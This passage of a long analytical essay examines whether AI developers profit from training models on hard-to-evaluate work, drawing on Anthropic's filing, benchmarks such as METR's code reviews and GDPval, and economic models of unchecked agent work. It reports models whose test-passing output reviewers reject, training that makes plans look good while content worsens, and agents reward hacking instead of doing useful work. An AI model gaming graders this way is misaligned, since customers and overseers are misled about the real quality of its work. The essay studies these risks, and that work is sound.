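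Anthropic doesn't pay itself those prices, but it gives up some sales when its researchers run Claude. The company said in its filing that it was short of computing power and had more customer demand than it could serve. Its management evidently thinks the research is worth more than those sales.

Computing costs are further evidence of this. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that of Anthropic's $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026, at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, and $2.38 billion to serving customers. Most of that $5.93 billion may well have paid for training models rather than for Claude doing research. These figures don't show how much paid for training tasks.

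In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic stated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The figure is self-reported and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the rise could partly reflect generous grading. Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. That share is easier to count, but it mostly describes engineering, where tests can check much of the result, rather than work such as choosing which experiment to run.

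In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That would mean moving from doing defined tasks to deciding what is worth researching, which is much harder to evaluate.

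*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up its own development, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If that is right, developers would want models to be good at research even if no customers paid for that work.

### Bills that depend on future sales

Anthropic's plans depend on money that customers haven't yet spent, unlike the revenue above. The Tech Portal reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five compute deals with the largest stated amounts would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the hardware. The company's third-quarter sales were equivalent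 to about $68 billion a year.

Investors have shown both confidence and doubt about whether demand will fill that gap. Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, and they first traded above that price. But OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it first sought, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it wanted.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue to recoup its commitments, and raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and its other products is nearing saturation. If coding revenue levels off while costs keep rising, the company will have to make up much of the difference with other work, most obviously advice and long projects outside software.

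## Is the most valuable work also the hardest to evaluate?

Advice and long projects outside software are hard to evaluate, but software, which has brought in much of the money so far, is among the easiest kinds of work to check. The claim that customers would pay most for hard-to-evaluate work may therefore be true of future sales but not past ones. Companies still have an incentive to train models on hard-to-evaluate tasks if a great deal of valuable work is hard to evaluate, even if value and difficulty don't rise together across the whole economy. A company that earns a lot from checkable tasks will still want to earn more from the rest.

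### Why value and difficulty might go together

A long project costs a lot because it uses a lot of skilled time. Its length also delays the result and makes it depend on more decisions. Expertise is expensive partly because buyers can't judge it, which makes advice a credence good. For example, a client who could tell whether a tax opinion was sound would need less help with tax. New research has no answer key because people pay for it to find answers they don't already have.

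Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, the summary of a conference talk, describes a "verification asymmetry" much like Wei's verifier's law, in which models improve rapidly at mathematics and code but make limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. This claim about model performance doesn't establish what the work is worth. Scale AI sells data and training environments to AI developers, so it benefits if they believe they need better ways to grade.

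### Well-paid work with a clear score

Coding is the most obvious counterexample, since it is one of the largest markets for AI and its output is unusually easy to check. Chip design is another, because engineers can use simulations to estimate a circuit's speed, power use and size before manufacturing it, although ruling out rare logical faults takes a lot of work.

Trading has an even clearer score, because profit is a number, but it can take years to tell whether the profit came from skill or luck. If a strategy beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and its yearly results typically vary by 10 points around that average, it would take about 16 years for the measured advantage to reach twice its standard error. A firm that makes thousands of small trades a day could find out much sooner whether its strategy works. The two strategies may be equally valuable, but only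 the second produces a reliable score soon enough to use for training.

Other professions also have valuable work with checkable results. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, all with outcomes a grader can verify. The best model on its leaderboard passes 45.9% of them. Its designers chose tasks that could be verified, so the test shows that such work exists in many industries but not how common it is.

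Plenty of work that is hard to evaluate pays little. Readers disagree about short stories at least as much as lawyers disagree about contracts, yet few people pay much for a short story. The price of work depends on how many people can do it and how much the buyer stands to gain or lose. Neither factor necessarily makes the work hard to evaluate, so value and difficulty of evaluation are probably only loosely related across whole occupations.

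### A whole job and its checkable parts

The link between how valuable work is and how hard it is to evaluate looks stronger within a single job. A software company sells a working product, and writing code is only one stage in making it. Someone also has to choose what to build, review the changes, release the product and persuade people to use it. Tests check the code far better than they check the other stages.

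In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding reaches the finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. For agents that work alongside the developer, the increase shrank more steeply, from 741% in lines of code to 20% in releases.

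Their explanation is that AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. A common way to write this is

Y = [½X^r + ½H^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

X is the output of the stage that AI speeds up, H is the human effort in the next stage, and Y is what the two produce together. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes r equal to −3. If X rises to 2.8 times its old level and H stays at 1, Y rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited free code, Y would rise by only 26%. At that point another hour of human review adds far more than another thousand lines of code, which is one reason some people expect profit to move to work that is hard to measure.

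The study doesn't prove that difficulty of evaluation causes the bottleneck. Reviewing code is a form of evaluation, but finding customers isn't. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also had no direct measure of quality and left out software that companies build for their own use.

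### When tests and reviewers disagree about code

Experiments in which people grade the same work quickly and then carefully give better evidence about evaluation itself. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The model could not see the tests those developers had written, and 38% of its attempts passed them.

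METR's staff then read 15 attempts closely, one per task, and judged that none could be merged into the project without further work. Four had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. These are rough guesses by people who don't maintain the projects, and large, mature projects have stricter standards than most software.

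METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports how maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, judged AI-written code. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether each change came from a model or a person. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that counts a software problem as solved if the tests pass.

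The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that their projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged about 24 points below those from the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't solve the problem.

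Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work. The gap seemed to widen by nearly 10 points a year, but this trend mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model at each date. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better.

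The two experiments suggest that tests may become less reliable as the work grows, even within software. In 2025 no attempt was ready, and the human versions of those changes averaged more than 500 lines. In 2026 about half of the passing attempts were acceptable, and the human versions averaged 17 lines. However, METR warns against comparing the results directly, and the 2026 maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, which the 2025 reviewers counted as a fault.

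### Freelance projects

Outside software, researchers have to rely more on human graders. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had already been paid to do them. The projects include architecture, product design, animation and data analysis, and took professionals 28.9 hours on average. Half cost $200 or less, though a few cost over $10,000. An agent receives the client's brief and files. Three graders then compare its result with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

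The team first tried scoring each project against its own list of criteria. It dropped this method because work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The method made grading easier but didn't reliably measure what the customer wanted.

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Clients had paid $1,720 for those projects, or 1.2% of the $143,991 they paid for the whole set, so on average they were worth about half as much as a project in the full set. The other agents showed a similar pattern, although each completed only a handful of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives higher scores from mid-2026: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

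Low scores on expensive work don't prove that the work is hard to evaluate. Graders in the original study needed only 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a client would accept a result. Many faults were obvious, such as corrupted files or a video that lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. The graders also had a professional's finished version to compare with, which a developer wouldn't have for a new project. Mazeika and colleagues expect graders to agree less often as the agents' work becomes more complex.

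The index also leaves out the hardest cases. It excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. All of these are common in well-paid jobs.

### Office tasks that take experts an hour to judge

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers more conventional professional work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked human and AI versions without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best among the models, matching or beating the human version 47.6% of the time.

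Careful grading took time. Doing one of the 220 tasks took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. GPT-5 could produce its attempt about 90 times faster than a person. Suppose an expert lets GPT-5 try once, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough, which happens 61% of the time. The total comes to

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

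That is only about 11% less than the expert would need alone, because checking and redoing the model's work takes up most of the time it saves. The calculation also leaves out the harm from serious errors. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts rated about 3% of them catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis.

OpenAI also trained a model to grade the tasks. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. By this measure, the model grades nearly as well as the more expensive experts, but the measure can't detect errors that the experts share.

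Models won most often on tasks that take a person under two hours, and less often as tasks grew longer. They also did worse when the instructions were vague. In a separate experiment, GPT-5's results got worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out where to find data and how to approach the problem. Managers usually leave out such details when they hand over a whole job.

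### Research without an answer key

Open-ended research ought to be the hardest work to evaluate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers, and asked members of the original teams to grade the results. One paper was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments.

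The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests, and then written long papers about negative results. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

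Automatic reviewers found many of the same faults as the humans. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to one outside AI reviewer that had rated their early drafts favourably. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything, which a developer would need to know before training on its scores.

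Two papers is a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected the design. The graders were still confident in their verdicts, which suggests that experts can recognise poor research even without an answer key. Evaluation was demanding because the most qualified graders were people who had already spent months on the same question.

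Some research is both new and checkable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems with definite answers, and that it has helped solve long-standing open problems. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line even if nobody knew beforehand that the theorem was true. They have no comparable way to judge whether a theorem was worth proving, and the failure of the agents in the other experiment was closer to a failure of that kind of judgment.

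### How strong is the link?

The studies above report how often careful graders agree, which gives a rough idea of how much random error a careful grade contains.

| Work | What the graders decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Mazeika and colleagues) | Whether a client would accept an agent's work | 94.4% |
| Freelance projects (Mazeika and colleagues) | Which of two agents did better, or neither | 56.9%, against 33% by chance |
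| Office tasks (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Which version is better | 71% |
| Conference papers (a test that Kirgis and colleagues cite) | Whether to accept a paper, by two committees | About 75% |
| Code changes (METR) | Whether to accept human code that the project had accepted before | 68% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The 94.4% agreement is high partly because almost every project failed, and two graders who rejected everything would agree every time. Conferences also reject most papers, so two committees that chose papers at random would still agree on more than half of them. The freelance figures are the most relevant to training, which depends on telling better attempts from worse ones. Graders easily recognised unacceptable work but agreed much less about which of two attempts was better.

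The evidence supports a moderate link between how valuable work is and how hard it is to evaluate. The link is strongest within a job, where bigger and less clearly specified pieces of work tend to be worth more and harder to evaluate, in software and elsewhere. Across occupations the link is probably weak, because software, chip design and some trading pay well and have clear scores. The link within jobs is enough for the argument about incentives, because a customer who wants a whole job done is also paying for the parts that are hard to evaluate.

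None of these studies set out to measure directly whether more valuable work is harder to evaluate. GDPval comes closest, since it has a dollar value for each task and several experts' verdicts on each attempt, so it could be used to test whether experts disagree more about higher-value tasks. But it calculates value as working time multiplied by a typical wage, so a memo that takes a lawyer two hours is valued at two hours' pay, even if it stops a company from making a ruinous purchase. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are clearly defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

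A direct test would need the price a client paid for a piece of work, the score graders gave it at the time, and a judgment a year or two later on whether it was any good. Software projects already keep some of these records, because old code stays in use and people report its faults. Law firms and consultancies know their prices, but they have little reason to collect and publish the other two.

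## Why would a developer train on work it cannot grade well?

Training with a flawed reward signal can be profitable because it may improve a model's work despite the grader's mistakes. It may also make the work look better than it is, which is just as profitable if customers can't tell the difference. One training run can easily do both, and the developer may not know how much of the apparent improvement is real.

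### An invented example

Suppose a manufacturer wants a plan for entering a foreign market and pays 100 for each plan it accepts. A good plan is worth 100 to the manufacturer, and a bad one is worth nothing. These figures are hypothetical.

A developer could train its model only on checkable tasks, such as code and mathematics. That model writes a good market plan in 30% of its attempts, and its failures are obvious. Or the developer could train directly on market plans with a flawed grader. In that case, 70% of the model's plans look good, but only 45% are good. The table also includes a worse case, in which the training has taught the model to improve the presentation of its plans while their content gets worse.

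| Training | Plans that look good | Plans that are good | Revenue per attempt if customers can judge | Revenue per attempt if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks only | 30% | 30% | 30 | 30 |
| Flawed grader | 70% | 45% | 45 | 70 |
| Flawed grader, worse case | 70% | 25% | 25 | 70 |

If customers can judge the plans, the developer earns an extra 15 per attempt from the flawed grader, and customers get more good plans than before. If customers can't judge them, the developer earns an extra 40 per attempt, of which 25 is payment for worthless plans.

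In the worse case, 45 of every 100 attempts are false successes. If customers catch a share d of these and refuse to pay for them, the developer's revenue per attempt is

70 − 45d

This stays above 30 until d reaches 40/45, or about 0.89. Although its model has become worse at planning, the developer still does better than it would by training only on checkable tasks, unless customers catch nearly nine out of ten bad plans.

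The gain depends on how convincing the cautious developer's bad plans are. Some would probably fool customers too, because language models write fluently whatever their later training. If 50% of the cautious developer's plans looked good, the gain from customers who can't judge would fall from 40 to 20. The gain would also shrink if the example included the cost of training, the sales a developer loses when customers feel cheated, and any compensation it has to pay for harm.

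### Why customers might accept unchecked work

The larger gain requires customers who pay for work they haven't properly checked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a reason to expect more such customers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can act independently across a wide range of work. The paper's model covers how companies use AI agents, not how developers train them, but it matters to the developer's choice because a company willing to use unchecked work is also willing to buy it.

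Catalini and colleagues rank all tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest). The cost of automating task i is

c_A = i / K

where K combines computing power with the knowledge available to AI. As K grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate. A company uses AI for a task when this cost is below w, the human wage. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w × t / S

where t is how long it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and S is the checkers' stock of experience. A company verifies the work only if this costs less than B, the most it is willing to spend on checking. Computing power can grow very fast, but people need years to build up experience. Comparing the two costs with their limits gives four zones of work.

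| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

A bug fix with good tests belongs in the Safe Industrial Zone, and a market plan whose results won't be known for five years probably belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone.

To see how the zones change, suppose the wage is 1 and K is 0.4, so AI is cheaper than a person for 40% of tasks. Suppose also that S is 4 and B is 0.5, so a company can afford to check any task whose result becomes clear within two years. If delays are spread evenly from zero to ten years, regardless of how hard tasks are to automate, that covers 20% of tasks. AI then does 8% of all tasks with affordable checking and 32% without it. If K doubles, these shares rise to 16% and 64%, so most of the new AI work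 goes unchecked even though checking has not become harder.

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. In the example, the gap grows from 20 to 60 percentage points. It is only a rough guide to how much work goes unchecked, because people can afford to check some tasks that AI can't yet do cheaply.

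Unchecked work can pay the company because it saves on wages immediately, while the damage may appear years later and fall on other people. One of their examples is a program that passes every test but contains a hidden weakness. They call this kind of harm a "Trojan Horse" externality, an externality being a cost that falls on people outside the deal. In their model, the company chooses its checking budget to minimise

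C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

C(B) is what a company spends on checking, L is the amount of agent work, s is the share the company verifies, and τ measures how closely the agents follow what people want. If the company leaves 80% of 1,000 units of agent work unchecked, and a tenth of the unchecked work goes against what people want, 80 units are harmful. Each of these units costs the company ℓ. If ℓ is zero, harmful work adds nothing to the company's costs, and the cheapest choice is to check as little as possible.

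Profit gives developers another reason to move towards hard-to-evaluate work. Catalini and colleagues predict that competition should push the price of any task that AI can do and people can measure down towards the cost of the computing. Profit would then move to work that nobody can measure yet, such as long-term research, and to firms that can guarantee results. A developer that sells mostly code would see its margins shrink and look for more profitable work. Catalini and colleagues warn that the higher margins may not last either, since a new way of measuring the work would expose it to the same competition.

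### What the model derives and what it assumes

Catalini and colleagues present their study as a working paper. It proves four propositions:

- With enough computing power, AI becomes cheaper than people for every task, while the share of tasks that people can afford to check is limited by their experience.
- If AI takes over the routine work through which people gain experience, and they don't practise in some other way, their ability to check declines.
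- For a given amount of human oversight, agents follow human intentions less closely as the measurability gap widens.
- Liability, practice and better monitoring tools all increase the share of work that companies check.

Wages, the checking budget, the growth of computing power and the formulas for the two costs are all assumptions of the model. The proofs are short because the widening gap follows largely from assuming that computing power grows much faster than people's ability to check.

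The formula for the cost of checking may overstate the cost of waiting. It includes an expert's wage for the whole delay before the outcome is known, on the assumption that the expert is responsible for the result until then. But an expert can be responsible for many plans at once and do other work while waiting. If waiting costs much less than the formula implies, fewer tasks belong in the Runaway Risk Zone.

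In the main model, checking costs less when more experienced people do it, because their wage doesn't rise with experience. In a later extension, experts' pay rises faster than their skill, so more experience makes checking more expensive. If that were true across the whole economy, a loss of experience would make checking cheaper, the opposite of what the second proposition implies.

The most important claims here, about profit, rivalry and why unchecked work pays, come from extensions that Catalini and colleagues say they have only sketched. The simplified formula for the checking budget omits part of their fuller version, in which a company's revenue rises with the share of work it verifies. With that part included, a company would pay for some checking even if it faced no liability. Its spending would fall to the minimum only if customers paid the same for checked and unchecked work.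 Like the invented example, the argument therefore depends on how well customers can judge what they buy.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the paper favourably in his newsletter, *Import AI 447* (Clark, 2026), but asks whether it is "theory slop". Parts of it read to him like AI-generated text, especially the economic theory, which seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument. He admits that he can't know. The paper's acknowledgements list four AI systems that helped, so AI had some part in the manuscript, but that doesn't make the algebra wrong.

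In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, the interviewer questioned Catalini about the paper's claim that AI would transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months, and about how much its argument depends on technology work. Catalini replied that current models can already do many whole jobs and that the remaining obstacle is checking their work. Evidence from freelance projects suggests that the obstacle is often the quality of the work itself. Claude Fable 5 completed only 15.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index in mid-2026, and graders in the original study had found many faults obvious.

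Catalini agreed that software is special because its feedback is fast, but argued that other fields will follow as AI turns more of their work into data. If he is right, work that is hard to evaluate now may become checkable, and developers will have less need for flawed graders.

### How a rival raises the price of restraint

Suppose the manufacturer tests two developers' models on ten market plans each. Three plans from the developer that trained only on checkable tasks look good, compared with seven from its rival. The manufacturer will probably sign with the rival, and the cautious developer will lose the whole contract, including the 30 per attempt it could have earned. The manufacturer has chosen well if the rival's model really is better, but it may have picked the worse planner.

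Rivalry can also lower the price every developer receives. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) describes a market in which customers can't tell authentic work from fraudulent work, so both sell at one price. The economist George Akerlof made this hidden-quality problem famous with used cars. Suppose ten developers each attempt 100 market plans, with the worse-case figures for the flawed grader. Customers can't tell whose plans are better, but they know from experience what share of the plans they buy turn out to be good, and they pay accordingly.

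| Developers using a flawed grader | Revenue per attempt for a cautious developer | Revenue per attempt with a flawed grader |
|---|---|---|
| None of ten | 30 | |
| One of ten | 26 | 61 |
| Nine of ten | 12 | 27 |
| All ten | | 25 |

When one developer switches to the flawed grader, 295 of the 340 plans sold are good, so the price falls to about 87. That developer sells more than twice as many plans as each of the others, which more than makes up for the lower price. The developers face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by switching, whatever the others do, but once all ten have switched, each earns 25 instead of the 30 they would have earned if none had.

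The dilemma depends on the figures. If the flawed grader raises real success to 45%, all ten developers earn 45 after switching, and none has reason to regret it. The dilemma also disappears if customers learn how good each developer's plans are on average, even if they still can't judge an individual plan. The cautious developer then earns 30 and a developer with the worse-case model earns 25. Customers know whose model they are using, so a shared price for all developers is an extreme case, but they often lack a reliable record of how each developer's work turned out.

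Catalini and colleagues also describe rivalry, mainly between countries, as a prisoner's dilemma. In their formula, a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula gives no value to safety, and nothing a country does changes its rival's capability, so a country following it would sacrifice safety for speed even without a rival. The formula therefore doesn't show that competition causes the sacrifice.

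In *Seeing real value from AI*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray reports Catalini's more practical version of the argument. Catalini doubts that calls to limit AI to helping human workers will succeed, because he thinks the pressure to compete is too strong. He would prefer governments to build checking into the way companies use AI. His view of competitive pressure is a judgement about how companies behave, much like Cotra's "racing forward" assumption, and does not follow from the model.

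### What could hold a developer back

A developer's reputation matters most when customers catch many of its failures. In the worse case of the invented example, suppose customers catch half of the false successes, which means they catch a bad plan in 22.5 of every 100 attempts. Training with the flawed grader still earns the developer 17.5 more per attempt than training only on checkable tasks. That gain disappears if each bad plan they catch costs the developer more than about 78 in later sales, which is less than the price of one plan. If customers catch only a tenth of the false successes, each one caught would have to cost nearly 800 in later sales to cancel the gain. Reputation therefore protects customers least where they are worst at judging the work. It also protects them less if every rival is equally unreliable, because unhappy customers have no better developer to switch to.

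Liability can work even when customers rarely notice a failure, if the penalty is large enough. If customers catch nothing, the worse-case model earns the developer 40 more per attempt and produces 0.45 false successes per attempt. An average payment of about 89 per false success would cancel the gain. If a bad plan caused 1,000 in damage and the developer had to pay in one case out of ten, the average payment would be 100, which is enough. But someone has to prove that the plan caused the loss, which is difficult when markets change and clients follow only part of the advice. Contracts can also leave the risk with the customer.

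Customers who know that AI work might fool them have to spend time checking it, which makes it worth less to them. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* argues that organisations can't absorb endless checking. It cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects were about 19% slower with AI tools, largely because they spent time writing instructions, waiting, and reviewing and correcting the output. Newer models have since replaced those tools, but customers still have to review the work.

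In OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, experts took about 27% as long to review a model's attempt as to do the task themselves. If checking each plan that looks good costs the manufacturer 27, then after checking, the better case of the flawed grader is worth about 26 per attempt (45 − 0.7 × 27) and the cautious model about 22 (30 − 0.3 × 27). The advantage shrinks from 15 to about 4, so the developer has little extra to charge for.

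A developer also wastes its computing power if the model learns nothing from the reward signal. Suppose that training on market plans would cost $300 million and bring in an extra $600 million if it worked. The developer would need a 50% chance of success to break even on average. It would also give up whatever else the computing power could have earned. That loss matters to a company such as Anthropic, which has reported more demand than it could serve. A small trial run can reveal that the signal is pure noise, because the model's scores won't improve. Scores still rise if the signal has a systematic error, so the developer needs a separate and better judge, at least for a sample of the work, to detect one.

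Market prices may also provide some restraint. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models companies whose AI agents divide their computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as reward hacking, that earns them a score. Pinter assumes that agents value both their company's profit and the score. If agents throughout the economy neglect useful work, companies need fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which draws agents back towards it.

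This restraint weakens if neglected work makes a disaster more likely for everyone, because a disaster cuts the companies' profits but not the agents' scores. Each company also ignores the risk it creates for others. Pinter finds that an economy can then settle into either little neglect or a lot. He asked leading AI models for plausible figures, and their central estimates, which are guesses rather than measurements, led only to little neglect.

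Pinter's model also assumes that the agents' liking for scores is fixed, although training could help create it. So it describes what happens after developers have made their choice. But it also shows that a small shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can make people better off if companies make it together, which does bear on that choice.

When a developer uses its own model for research, a convincing but wrong result brings in no revenue and may send a team in the wrong direction. If research were worth the same as the market plans, the developer would gain 15 per attempt from the flawed grader in the better case and lose 5 in the worse one, with no extra revenue from false successes. It therefore has a stronger reason to check its graders for research than for advice it sells. But research is so hard to evaluate that the developer could be losing 5 per attempt without noticing.

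## Are developers already training on this work?

Developers have trained models on some hard-to-evaluate work for years, because RL from human feedback also covers open-ended questions. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works similarly, except that a model rates the answers against written principles. Both mostly shape short replies in a conversation. The argument about incentives concerns longer and more expensive work, such as a legal memo or a market plan, and much of the evidence about training on such work comes from companies that sell training material to developers.

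### What an RL environment contains

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people around the start of 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They don't name the interviewees, who worked at startups that build RL environments, at leading AI developers, and at smaller, newer developers.

An RL environment is a simulated workplace, made up of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and the files and applications those actions change. A task adds an instruction and a grader that checks the result. In a copy of Airbnb's website, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. In a copy of Excel, it might be to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution.

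A copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one. The prices vary widely.

| What the developer buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
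| One unusually complex software task | $20,000, but rarely | Barber and Denain |
| Contract for a quarter | Often from $100,000 to several million | Barber and Denain |

The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They also report that OpenAI bought hundreds of these website copies to train ChatGPT Agent, which would have cost several million dollars at that price. Two founders told Barber and Denain that buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

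### How much developers spend

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an undated analysis by an investment firm, estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers that focus on coding and computer use, and projected that it would grow three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring that spending to only $450 million. The $1 billion may also include suppliers in other fields, which the estimate leaves out.

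Both sums are small compared with the cost of computing. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, $1 billion is about 2.5% of a year's spending.

Suppliers' sales show how fast the wider market for training material has grown. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade such material, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 (2026) summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. About 91% of the revenue came from companies that develop general AI models. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $2.3 million a day in that period. In February it paid them just over $1.5 million a day, according to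 Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider article. The experts earned up to $100 an hour, so the February sum paid for at least 15,000 hours of work a day.

Mercor raised another $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody, claims a network of more than five million experts (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). The number working at any one time is probably much smaller, since Мінфін puts the number of contractors in February at just over 30,000. Mercor is also looking for customers among Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

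Other suppliers have grown too. Snorkel AI's annualised revenue rose from roughly $20 million to more than $350 million in a year, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Surge AI reportedly took in $1.2 billion in 2024. TechBriefly's *Scale AI expands into RL environments for AI agents* (2025) reports that Surge set up a unit for RL environments after a "significant increase" in requests.

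Some of this growth came at Scale AI's expense. Kourabi and Patel put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, but several developers mostly stopped buying from it after Meta acquired a 49% stake in June 2025. According to a Scale executive interviewed in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), more than half of the company's training work now involves RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

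These sums also cover testing finished models and writing example answers for models to imitate, and none of the suppliers publishes how much it earns from tasks that are hard to evaluate.

### What a task costs to run

A developer pays for a task once but uses computing power every time a model attempts it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu estimated in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (August 2025) that this computing would soon cost about $2,400 per task. They were writing for Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, so they had an interest in persuading developers that buying cheap tasks wastes money.

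They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run and produces 500,000 tokens (fragments of words) in each attempt. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which is what xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model. One run then costs

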